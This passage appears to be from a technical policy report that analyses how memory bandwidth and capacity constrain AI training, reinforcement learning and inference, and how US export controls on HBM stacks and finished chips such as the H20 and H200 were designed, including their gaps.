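The table also leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results that chips keep to calculate the gradients. These can take more memory than everything else combined. For DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists 36 GB per GPU for weights and gradients, 32 GB for the optimizer's records and 131 GB for activations. The total of about 200 GB is more than a B200 can hold.

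Developers can save memory by discarding most activations and calculating them again when needed. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that this cuts the activations of a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from 60 GB to about 8 GB and increases computation by 33 percent. Of the six operations per weight and token mentioned earlier, two are for processing the text and four for the gradients, so processing the text a second time adds two operations, or a third. A.X K2's developers recalculated activations in every layer.

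For a dense frontier model, however, the minimum number of chips matters little in practice. Training a trillion-weight model on 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The 200 H100s that could just hold the model would need 48 years at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. Finishing in three months would take about 39,000 H100s, whose combined memory is almost 200 times the 16 TB required. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to use that combined memory by giving each chip a share of the records instead of a full copy. Dividing the weights among the chips as well requires 50 percent more communication.

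Mixture-of-experts models train on a number of chips much closer to the minimum that memory allows. If the trillion-weight model uses only 32 billion weights per token, training on the same text takes about 1,200 H100s for three months. That is six times the number needed to hold the weights, gradients and averages, down from 200 times when the model uses every weight, because the arithmetic falls by 97 percent while the memory needed stays the same.

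Even when the cluster has enough memory in total, too little memory per chip can slow training. According to *TRANSIT* (2026), developers may have to split a model across more GPUs than efficient computation requires, so each GPU does smaller multiplications and exchanges more messages. *K2-V2* (2025), which reports training on H200s, advises against splitting the model by layers when each GPU has enough memory and the batch is small, because training runs faster without it. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) compared H100, H200 and AMD MI250 systems and found that fewer GPUs with more memory could outperform a larger number when communication was the bottleneck, but only after careful tuning. In other cases the larger number performed better.

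The minimum also applies only if everything stays in HBM. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) reports a system that could train a trillion-weight model on a single server of sixteen V100s, with 512 GB of HBM in total, by keeping most of the data in slower memory. A limit on HBM capacity can therefore make training a large model slower and less convenient, but it doesn't set a firm maximum on the model's size.

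### The steps that bandwidth does limit

Between the large multiplications, the chip does many small jobs, such as normalization, which rescales a set of numbers to a standard range. These jobs are memory-bound because the chip performs only a few operations on each number it fetches. Engineers reduce memory traffic by fusing several steps into one program that reads each number once. Dao and colleagues point out that this helps less in training than in inference, because the chip must still save intermediate results to calculate the gradients.

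Attention used to take more time than any other memory-bound step. It produces a table with a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 1,024 tokens gives about a million scores. The model makes many of these tables in each layer. Standard software wrote each table to HBM, read it back to turn the scores into proportions, wrote the proportions to HBM, and then read those back too.

Dao and colleagues' FlashAttention method avoids storing the full table. It loads small blocks of the inputs into the processor's own memory and carries out all the steps there. Turning scores into proportions normally requires the whole row, so the program keeps a running maximum and total, and corrects its earlier results as new blocks arrive. To calculate the gradients later, it recalculates the scores instead of fetching them.

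In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2 on an A100, this raised the number of operations by 13 percent but cut HBM traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 ms. The program ran almost six times as fast despite doing more arithmetic, which is good evidence that memory traffic had been the main limit.

FlashAttention's gain over a whole training run depended on the comparison. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as it did with two widely used software packages. BERT-large, an older language model, trained only 15 percent faster than the record in an industry benchmark, where engineers had already tuned the software heavily and the texts were only 512 tokens long. Fused attention has since become standard, and in the H200 measurements described earlier, attention over a full prompt reached the arithmetic limit. FlashAttention shows that better software can remove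 much of a memory-bandwidth limit, although people sometimes cite it as proof that memory bandwidth limits training.

Updating the weights has an even lower arithmetic intensity. For each weight, Adam reads 14 bytes, writes 14, and performs around a dozen operations. But the update happens only once per batch, and batches are huge. *Dion3* (2026) models the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token, on 2,048 H100s with 67 million tokens per batch. At the assumed 40 percent of peak speed, each batch takes about 16 seconds. If the chips shared the Adam update equally, its memory traffic would take about 4.5 ms, or 0.03 percent of that time.

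### Moving data between chips

A large training run also has to move data between chips, over links that are much slower than HBM. Developers can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and divide the text among the groups, but the groups must combine their gradients after every batch. If developers split individual matrices across chips, the chips must combine partial results after every multiplication. Assigning different layers to different chips requires less traffic, but chips can sit idle waiting for results from earlier layers.

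Communication already slows training considerably. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that sending tokens to their experts and back can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time if engineers don't optimize it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), on the Apertus models, reports that communication limits large-scale training more than peak arithmetic speed does. After much tuning, the team kept about 80 percent of training efficiency when it scaled a 70-billion-weight model up to 4,096 GPUs.

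Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run can get. They assume a three-month run, a batch of about 4 million tokens, about 100 layers and 20 tokens of text per weight, on chips that never fail. For H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers, efficiency starts to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 operations. Larger runs are possible with more chips, but each chip contributes less. At about 2 × 10^31 operations, runs reach a "latency wall", where no number of chips could finish in three months. This is because the model has to process its layers and batches in order, and each multiplication takes at least several microseconds, including the exchange of results.

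The batch size matters so much because it determines how finely developers can divide the work. Adding chips while keeping the batch fixed gives each chip a smaller piece of every multiplication, and its arithmetic intensity falls until HBM bandwidth does become a limit. In the simplified version of their model, the 2 × 10^28 ceiling is proportional to the square of HBM bandwidth and to the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers. Halving HBM bandwidth would lower the ceiling to about 5 × 10^27, while halving the bandwidth between servers would lower it to about 10^27. Limiting the bandwidth between servers would therefore restrict the very largest pretraining runs more than limiting HBM bandwidth would.

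No known training run has come close to the ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Anthropic's Mythos may have used about 10^27 operations, according to an estimate posted under *my picture of the present in ai* on the forum LessWrong, which is based on guesses about the company's hardware. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would rise from 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 operations in just under two years.

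But the ceiling has probably risen, because it also grows with the square of the batch size. Kimi K2's batch of 67 million tokens is about 17 times as large as the one Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. If a dense model could use a batch that large without wasting data, the ceiling would rise about 280-fold. The gain is much smaller for a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2, because the formula also divides by the ratio of total experts to active experts.

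Larger batches start to waste data above the critical batch size, where adding more text to each batch brings rapidly diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this size grows with the sixth root of training compute. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit in which it grows with the amount of training text to the power 0.47. If text and model size grow together, that is roughly the fourth root of compute, which is faster than they assumed but slower than the cube root in their optimistic case. For 20 trillion tokens, the fit gives a critical batch size of about 40 million tokens, but the fit comes from a model with only 302 million weights. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original theory of critical batch size no longer matches the way developers schedule pretraining. The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph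 themselves call the growth of batch sizes a crucial question that has had too little research.

Developers may also be able to train models with less communication between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of chips trained separately for 500 steps before combining their results. The resulting model, which had 150 million weights, performed about as well as with constant communication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes from simulations that such methods can reach the compute thresholds in existing and proposed rules, though its figures are very uncertain above 10^26 operations.

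### Why reinforcement learning is different

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The improved model then has to write new answers. The writing stage, called a rollout, uses the same software as ordinary inference and is almost entirely decode when the reasoning is long. Under one common method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers get the same score.

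Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect earlier measurements of systems that wait for all the answers before updating the weights. Rollouts took about 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of the time in those measurements. In their own tests, the share was 49 percent with ordinary answers and 58 percent with longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured an average of 64 percent for a 7-billion-weight model, and *SRT* (2026) measured an average of 65 percent for a 1.5-billion-weight model across four training methods.

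Answer length explains much of this variation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models in two stages. In the short first stage, generation took 37 percent of the time for the 8-billion-weight model and 23 percent for the 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. In the second stage, as the reasoning grew longer, it took 81 and 87 percent, respectively.

The worked example from the previous section gives similar figures. Writing an 8,000-token answer with a 70-billion-weight model took 4.6 seconds of an H200's time in theory. Training on that answer takes six operations per weight per token, or about 8.7 seconds at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, so generation would take a third of the total time. But real systems mostly reach 20 to 50 percent of their theoretical generation speed, so generation would take 9 to 23 seconds, or 51 to 73 percent of the total.

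The shortfall arises partly because answers differ greatly in length. When *EfficientRollout* tested Llama 3.1 8B, 99 percent of the answers in one step finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. For most of that step, the chips were generating only a handful of answers, so each fetch of the weights produced very few tokens. *SortedRL* (2026) names HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on rollout speed. That holds for large models, but for small models on fast chips, the program-launch delays described earlier probably take up part of the time.

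Developers can shorten the wait by generating new answers while other chips are still updating the weights. However, the model then learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote, which can make training less effective.

It is much less clear how much of a frontier model's training goes to reinforcement learning, because leading developers rarely publish the split. For CantoneseLLM v2, the main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, while the other training stages, excluding the short first one, took 327 in total. But this small project started from models that others had pretrained, so its split is weak evidence about frontier models.

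### What each limit would do to a training run

Halving an H100's memory bandwidth would raise its break-even intensity to about 590 operations per byte. Multiplications like those in Falcon-180B, at about 1,370 operations per byte, would run as fast as before. Multiplications account for 70 percent of the time in Llama 3 405B's training, so the run would take only about 30 percent longer even if everything else were memory-bound. The actual increase would be smaller, because some of the remaining time is communication. A mixture-of-experts model could slow down more. Its training could take perhaps 50 percent longer if all its work besides multiplications were memory-bound, and longer still if its smaller multiplications became memory-bound too.

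Halving the capacity instead would double the minimum for a trillion-weight model to 400 H100s, still far below the 39,000 that a dense model needs to finish in three months. The developer would have to recalculate more activations, which takes up to a third more computation, or split the model more finely. A developer who already recalculates all activations could only split the model more finely. The mixture-of-experts model on 1,200 chips would be affected most, because its weights, gradients and averages would fill a third of the halved memory even without activations.

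A bandwidth limit would slow reinforcement learning much more. If generation takes 50 to 87 percent of each step and is fully memory-bound, halving the bandwidth makes the step 50 to 87 percent longer. A capacity limit would also slow generation, by reducing the number of answers the chips can generate at once. In the earlier example, cutting an H200's memory by a quarter reduced output by a third. If generation took 65 percent of the step, that cut would make the step about 30 percent longer. Pooling more chips would recover some of that loss, and reinforcement learning needs a pool anyway because training takes much more memory than running the model. A 70-billion-weight model takes up 70 GB when it runs at 8 bits, but 1,120 GB when it trains, which nearly fills eight H200s.

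The effect on a whole training program depends on how chip time is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which is unpublished. If generation takes 65 percent of reinforcement-learning time and pretraining doesn't slow down, halving the bandwidth would lengthen the program by 6.5 percent when reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the chip time, and by about a third when it accounts for half.

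## Controlling memory as a component: the US rule of December 2024

A government can restrict memory by limiting how much a finished accelerator has, or by controlling the HBM stacks before they go into one. The United States began with the stacks. Its export controls had covered AI processors since October 2022, but a Chinese company with its own processor design could still buy HBM abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made those purchases subject to a license. BIS published the rule on December 5, 2024, effective December 2, and gave HBM sellers until December 31 to comply.

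This was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. Buyers still had four weeks to take delivery of more stacks, and orders already on their way to port on January 6, 2025 could go ahead if the export was complete by February 3.

### Why BIS added memory

BIS argues that for both training and inference, memory capacity and bandwidth have to rise by a similar amount as processors get faster, or the processors can't be fully used. The calculations in the earlier sections support this for decode and reinforcement learning, but less well for pretraining a dense model. However, a designer who can't get HBM at all may have to give up most of a chip's bandwidth, as Rubin CPX shows.

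BIS also observed that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. This argument is more distinctive, because export limits on arithmetic speed can't stop a processor that is designed and made in China and so never needs an export license. But if that processor needs HBM stacks from South Korea, those stacks have to cross a border, where export controls can apply. BIS said it aimed to slow China's efforts to produce its own advanced AI chips. The rule is therefore mainly a control on manufacturing, and it sets no limit on how much memory a data center in China may have.

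### The density threshold

BIS keeps a catalog of goods that may need an export license, called the Commerce Control List. Item 3A090 of the list covers AI processors, and the December rule added a paragraph to it, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimeters

The exporter calculates density from the bandwidth and area of the stack or, if the stack is inside a package, those of the package. Height and capacity don't affect the result, so a stack of twelve dies has the same density as a stack of eight with the same bandwidth and area.

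The definition includes DRAM that doesn't follow the JEDEC standards. Otherwise a supplier could change the number of wires slightly and argue that the product was no longer HBM. The definition also includes stacks permanently attached to a logic chip that serves only as a control interface. The base die at the bottom of an ordinary stack does much the same job, so without this provision a seller might have claimed that every stack was partly a processor.

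BIS stated that all HBM stacks then in production were above the threshold. It did not list their areas, so the table below assumes typical sizes: 92 square millimeters for HBM2, 10 by 11 mm for HBM2E, 11 by 11 mm for HBM3E, and 12 by 14 mm for a GDDR7 chip, which has 32 wires running at 32 Gb/s. The last column gives the area at which each product's density would be exactly 2, to show how much an error in these sizes would matter.

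| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area for a density of 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 410–460 | 110 | 3.7–4.2 | 205–230 |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 | 600 |
| GDDR7 | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | 64 |

The threshold falls in a wide gap between HBM and GDDR7, the fast graphics memory most likely to be confused with it. Even HBM2 has more than three times the bandwidth density of GDDR7, so BIS could restrict HBM without also restricting the memory in consumer electronics. A GDDR7 chip of this size would need to carry 84 Gb/s on each wire to reach the threshold.

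BIS limited bandwidth density rather than plain bandwidth because it thought designers could otherwise switch to a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost. If the rule had covered only stacks with more than 300 GB/s of bandwidth, a manufacturer could have replaced one 1,200 GB/s stack with four 300 GB/s stacks, each a quarter of the area. The chip would have had the same total bandwidth, and none of its stacks would have needed a license. A density limit that covers the original stack also covers the four smaller ones, because their bandwidth per unit of area is the same.

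Density also matters because space beside a processor is scarce. Eight sites the size of an HBM2E stack cover 880 square millimeters. Filling them with memory just below the threshold would give the chip 1.76 TB/s of bandwidth, about half that of an H100. Eight HBM3E stacks take up slightly more room and provide 9.6 TB/s.

However, a density threshold doesn't limit a chip's total bandwidth. GDDR chips sit on the circuit board, where there is more room. Sixteen GDDR7 chips, covering about 2,700 square millimeters in total, would supply the 2 TB/s that SemiAnalysis expected for Rubin CPX.

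Since capacity doesn't count toward the threshold, a supplier could also design a stack that is large but slow. A 110-square-millimeter stack with 1,024 wires running at 1.7 Gb/s each would provide just under 220 GB/s and need no license, even if it held 36 GB. Eight of them would give a chip 288 GB of memory at about 1.75 TB/s. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 8,192-token sequences, this chip could serve 81 users at about 490 tokens a second in total, more than half of what an H200 achieves. Each user would get only six tokens a second, which is too slow for conversation but acceptable for work that runs overnight. Suppliers will redesign a product to fit a threshold when the market is large enough, as NVIDIA did with the A800 and H800.

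### How the rule covers memory made in South Korea

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, largely in South Korea. US export law applies to their stacks through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over some foreign goods because they are made with American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that adding HBM to item 3A090 brought foreign-made stacks under the version of this rule that already applied to AI processors.

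A foreign stack is covered if it is the direct product of certain controlled US technology or software. It is also covered if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, which can be a single machine, is the product of such technology. In a related part of the December rule, BIS concluded that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume at least one was used to make any integrated circuit.

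The rule requires a license to ship HBM to Macau and to the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. China is the most important of them, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. When BIS wrote the December rule, the agency's restrictions on AI processors covered more destinations, including countries in groups D:1 and D:4. A seller could send HBM to a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 without a license, unless another restriction applied.

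One such restriction requires a seller to get a license to ship stacks anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Malaysia. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the stacks freely, so it is up to the seller to find out whether the buyer plans to resell them.

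For shipments to China and the other listed destinations, BIS presumes it will approve an application if neither the customer nor its parent company is headquartered in one of those places. This lets an American or Korean company supply its own plant in China. BIS presumes it will deny all other applications.

A temporary general license, valid until December 31, 2026, was meant to let some of these foreign-owned plants assemble, test and distribute products containing HBM in China without applying for a license, as long as the final users were elsewhere. But BIS appears to have made a drafting error. The general license lifts only the requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the regulations, and the same rule expressly moved HBM from that paragraph to another, so read literally, the general license doesn't lift the HBM requirement.

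### License Exception HBM

Some chip designers send stacks to China only to have them packaged with a processor. License Exception HBM lets suppliers ship for this purpose without applying for a license, under strict conditions:

- The stack's density must be below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter.
- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of allied countries that includes South Korea, and must not have a parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
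- The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part, and neither can other intermediaries, except for freight forwarders and customs agents that the packaging site has hired.
- The packaging can't take place at a facility in Macau or a D:5 country that also makes advanced chips.
- The finished chip must not exceed the processor thresholds in item 3A090, with one exception for work under the temporary general license.

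The density condition limits the exception to memory that was three generations behind HBM3E. By the figures in the table, HBM2 qualifies at 2.8, but HBM2E is too dense at 3.7. Even an HBM2 stack would reach the limit if its wires each carried about 2.4 Gb/s instead of the standard 2.

A packaging site owned by an American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other site, such as one under Chinese ownership, must send the finished chips back to the exporter. The exporter counts the stacks inside them, compares the count with the number it sent, and only then forwards the chips to the customer.

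If the two numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it forwards the chips or sends any more stacks to that designer or site. If it can't, it must report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) within 60 days of noticing the problem, listing the quantities, the designer, the site, the end use and its efforts to explain the discrepancy. BIS expected only about ten such reports a year. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (BIS, 2024) gave the exception its own code.

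With a 1 percent tolerance, a site receiving 100,000 stacks could lose 1,000 without triggering an investigation. The limit is also tight for an honest site, because only stacks inside finished chips count as returned. If workers ruin 2 percent of the stacks during packaging, the exporter has to explain a discrepancy even though no stack has gone missing. The exporter could avoid this by also collecting the damaged stacks, but the rule doesn't require it. A similar count could be useful in an international agreement, where inspectors would have to allow for such waste.

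### Equipment for making HBM

Restricting imports gives Chinese memory makers a reason to produce HBM themselves, so BIS also restricted the machines they would need. Two of the new controls cover equipment for through-silicon vias, the metal-filled holes that connect the dies in a stack. One covers machines that can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, remove more than 7 micrometers of silicon a minute, and keep the depth even to within 2 percent across a wafer. BIS chose these figures to cover volume production of advanced packages but not older processes. The other control covers machines that thin the back of the wafer until the ends of the holes are exposed.

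These controls also cover foreign machines made with US technology. However, BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, as long as the exporter has no Chinese parent. BIS granted no such exemption for HBM itself.

BIS also changed the definition of advanced DRAM that determines which Chinese factories face broader restrictions on supplies and on help from American citizens and companies. The old definition depended on how finely a factory could print its circuits, so a factory could stack older dies into HBM without meeting it. The December rule instead covered DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or with more than 0.288 gigabits of capacity per square millimeter of footprint. Stacking dies raises the capacity measured by the second test, so a 16 GB HBM2E stack on 110 square millimeters has about 1.2 gigabits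 per square millimeter, four times the threshold.

Under a note to the definition, however, companies had to measure capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large as gigabits, so the same stack would measure 0.15 and fall outside the control. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the unit. It also widened both tests, to cells below 0.0026 square micrometers and densities above 0.20 gigabits, because BIS had taken the original figures from a theoretical industry model that didn't match the DRAM that factories actually made. A third test now covers any DRAM with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

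### Chips that combine memory and a processor

The most important drafting choice in 3A090.c is to exclude HBM stacks already packaged with logic, if the package's "dominant function" is processing. BIS judges such a package by its processor's scores, under the older paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

BIS explained that it was concerned about stacks exported on their own, and that the controls on finished products were sufficient for the memory inside them. The exclusion fits its aim of slowing Chinese chip production, since a factory can't easily build a new accelerator around memory that is already attached to another processor. The exclusion also keeps the rule simple, because without it every product containing HBM would have needed a license for China, however weak its processor.

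But the processor paragraphs depend on TPP, the score for arithmetic speed, and on TPP per unit of chip area, not on memory. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is completely outside item 3A090, whatever memory it has.

That much arithmetic can be enough for decode. In the earlier example with 26 users, a processor with a TPP just under 1,600, a tenth of the H200's, would take about 21 ms to do the arithmetic for each step. If it had the H200's memory, reading that memory would take 29.1 ms, so memory would still be the limit, and the processor could in theory write the same 890 tokens a second as the H200. It would be much slower at prefill, taking about six seconds to read an 8,192-token prompt instead of 0.6, but an operator could leave prefill to other chips.

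NVIDIA's H20 already existed when BIS wrote the rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold of one of the processor tests, but its memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is higher than the H100's. The December rule required a license to send a Chinese buyer a single HBM2 stack, but not to send an H20. BIS later restricted chips like the H20 through separate limits on finished products.

Smugglers could also exploit the exclusion. BIS set no numerical test for when processing is a chip's dominant function, so an exporter could package expensive HBM stacks with a cheap processor and ship them as an unrestricted chip. A buyer who could detach the stacks would have the memory BIS meant to withhold. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reports that HBM from South Korea has reached China in such packages.

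This route makes the conditions of License Exception HBM easy to avoid. A designer who sends stacks to China for packaging is limited to HBM2 and may have to account for each stack. If a non-Chinese company has HBM3E packaged in Taiwan with a processor below the thresholds, it can export the result to China with no density limit and without accounting for the stacks. BIS could have narrowed this gap by setting a minimum ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, below which a package would still count as memory. The H200 has 3.3 points of TPP per GB/s and the H20 has 0.6, while a package with only a nominal processor would have close to zero. A low minimum would catch such packages but not chips like the H20, which would have to be dealt with separately.

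The January 2025 rule made it harder to misdescribe a processor, but did little about this problem. It told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that a processor made with 16/14-nanometer or finer technology is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is to confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which is enough even if the package contains HBM. The presumption doesn't apply to a simple processor made with older technology.

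### How well designed the rule is

The best argument for controlling stacks is that it affects chips that processor limits can't reach. It also requires the cooperation of very few companies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron were making advanced HBM in large quantities, and all three depend on US technology and customers. The density threshold is clear, since an exporter can check it with two numbers from a product's documentation, and in 2024 hardly any memory was borderline.

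However, the rule depends on sellers knowing where their memory stacks end up. BIS wrote in January 2025 that its controls on advanced chips had been effective but had not entirely prevented diversion to China, and that it had seen persistent attempts to evade them through intermediaries and shell companies. BIS was mainly discussing processors, but memory stacks are smaller and could go to many more countries without a license, so they were probably at least as easy to divert.

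The month before compliance also weakened the rule, because buyers could stockpile HBM during that time and put it into chips later. BIS said it set the delay to give companies time to adjust. With a shorter delay, suppliers would have lost some orders, but China would have ended up with fewer stacks. How much HBM Chinese companies have obtained since then depends on their own production as well as on smuggling.

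### Changes since 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the regulations around 3A090.c several times. In January 2025 its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, made memory stacks eligible for a second exception, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so the exception has presumably lapsed. In February 2025 BIS issued a correction that reprinted item 3A090 in full and kept both the threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimeter and the exclusion for co-packaged chips.

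The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, introduced a bandwidth ceiling for some finished chips but did not amend the Commerce Control List. In February BIS removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5 after the US ended its arms embargo on the country, so HBM shipments there no longer need a license under this item. In April BIS changed a date in a note that applies only to processors.

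A larger revision took effect on November 19, 2026. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes new restrictions on data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, narrower options for overcoming the presumption about processors, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. It mentions no change to the HBM threshold, but the revision amends the parts of the regulations that contain 3A090.c, its license requirement and License Exception HBM, so the 2024 wording is worth checking against the current text.

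The same revision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the affected goods "covered advanced computing items". If that term includes HBM stacks sold separately, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent can no longer buy them as freely as the 2024 rule allowed.

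## Limiting the memory bandwidth of finished chips

The US export limits of October 2023 were based on a processor's total processing performance (TPP) and its TPP per square millimeter. NVIDIA designed the H20 to be just low enough on both to avoid the limits, and gave it slightly better memory than the H100. In April 2025 the US government added memory bandwidth to its restrictions on finished chips. Since January 2026, an advanced chip has had to stay under two ceilings, one of them on memory bandwidth, to get a more favorable license review for export to China.

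### What the H20 gave up and what it kept

The strictest tier of the 2023 limits starts at a TPP of 4,800. A second tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and at least 1.6 points of TPP per square millimeter, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 3.2 points per square millimeter. The H20 narrowly misses both tests. Its TPP of 2,368 is too low for the first, and its 814-square-millimeter processor gives it 2.9 points per square millimeter, too few for the second. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, described the H20 as designed specifically for the Chinese market.

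| | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillions of FLOP/s) | 148 | 990 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 1.19 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 80 | 1.20 |
| Break-even intensity (operations per byte) | 37 | 295 | 0.13 |

To match the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s, a buyer needs 1,000 × 990 ÷ 148, or about 6,700 H20s. Those H20s have eight times the combined memory bandwidth of the H100s (26,800 TB/s against 3,350 TB/s) and eight times the memory capacity. A rule that added up arithmetic speed would count the two sets as equal.

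The buyer would have to pay for and power almost seven times as many chips, so a comparison of equal numbers is also useful. This one uses the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, with 8-bit weights and sequences of 8,192 tokens, on servers whose eight chips share one copy of the model. In theory, eight H100s have room for 212 sequences and can write 8,900 tokens a second, while eight H20s have room for 260 and can write 10,800, or 22 percent more. The H100s would use 9 percent of their arithmetic speed and the H20s about 74 percent. Real software rarely gets that close to a chip's arithmetic limit while also using all of its memory bandwidth, so the H20's actual lead is probably smaller.

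In prefill, by contrast, the H100 is faster. One H100 needs about 0.6 seconds to read an 8,192-token prompt, while one H20 needs about 4 seconds. If each chip runs prefill and then decode, the H20 is faster overall only when the prompt is less than about 0.4 times as long as the answer. The H20 would suit a reasoning model that writes 8,000 tokens about a short question, but it would take about four times as long as an H100 to condense 8,000 tokens into 500.

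The H20 is far worse than the H100 at pretraining. In the earlier example, 8,000 H100s reached the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about five weeks, at 40 percent of their peak speed. The same number of H20s, also at 40 percent of their peak, would take about eight months. They might run at more than 40 percent, because memory would seldom slow them down, but even at 100 percent they would need 14 weeks. In 2025 Verdict, citing Bloomberg, similarly reported that the H20 doesn't match NVIDIA's flagship chips in training but is suitable for inference.

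Reinforcement learning falls in between. If H100s spend 65 percent of each step writing answers, the same number of H20s would take almost three times as long to finish the step, because they are slow at updating the weights. But a developer with both chips could use the H20s to write the answers and the H100s to update the weights. Eighty-two H20s would write answers as fast as 100 H100s.

### April 2025: bandwidth enters the rules for finished chips

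On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other countries in group D:5, or to companies headquartered there. According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the requirement also covers any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and its equivalents.

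The government notified companies directly instead of publishing a rule, and the filing contains no numbers. Read literally, the filing puts the memory threshold at the H20's own 4,000 GB/s. Press reports gave a much lower figure, about 1,400 GB/s, which better fits the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched for China in August 2025. The earlier RTX 5090D had 32 GB of GDDR7 memory and 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth. For the V2, NVIDIA removed a quarter of the data wires, which left 24 GB and 1,344 GB/s, but didn't change the arithmetic speed. It would have had little reason to do this under a 4,000 GB/s threshold. This evidence is only indirect, and a rule writer shouldn't treat 1,400 GB/s as an official number.

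A ceiling of that size makes bandwidth more expensive but doesn't cap the total bandwidth someone can buy. A buyer needs three RTX 5090D V2 cards to match the memory bandwidth of one H20, and four to match its memory capacity. Data also moves much more slowly between these cards than between H20s, which makes them a poor replacement for running large models.

Nvidia (2025) reported that the license requirement led to a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, in a quarter ending April 27 when H20 sales were $4.6 billion. The restriction didn't last in its original form. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration signaled in late July that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China.

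### January 2026: two ceilings for the H200

The administration then went further and opened the way for a much more powerful chip. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into a rule on January 15, 2026. Previously BIS had presumed that it would deny any such application. It now decides case by case if a chip meets both of these conditions:

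- a TPP of less than 21,000
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 GB/s

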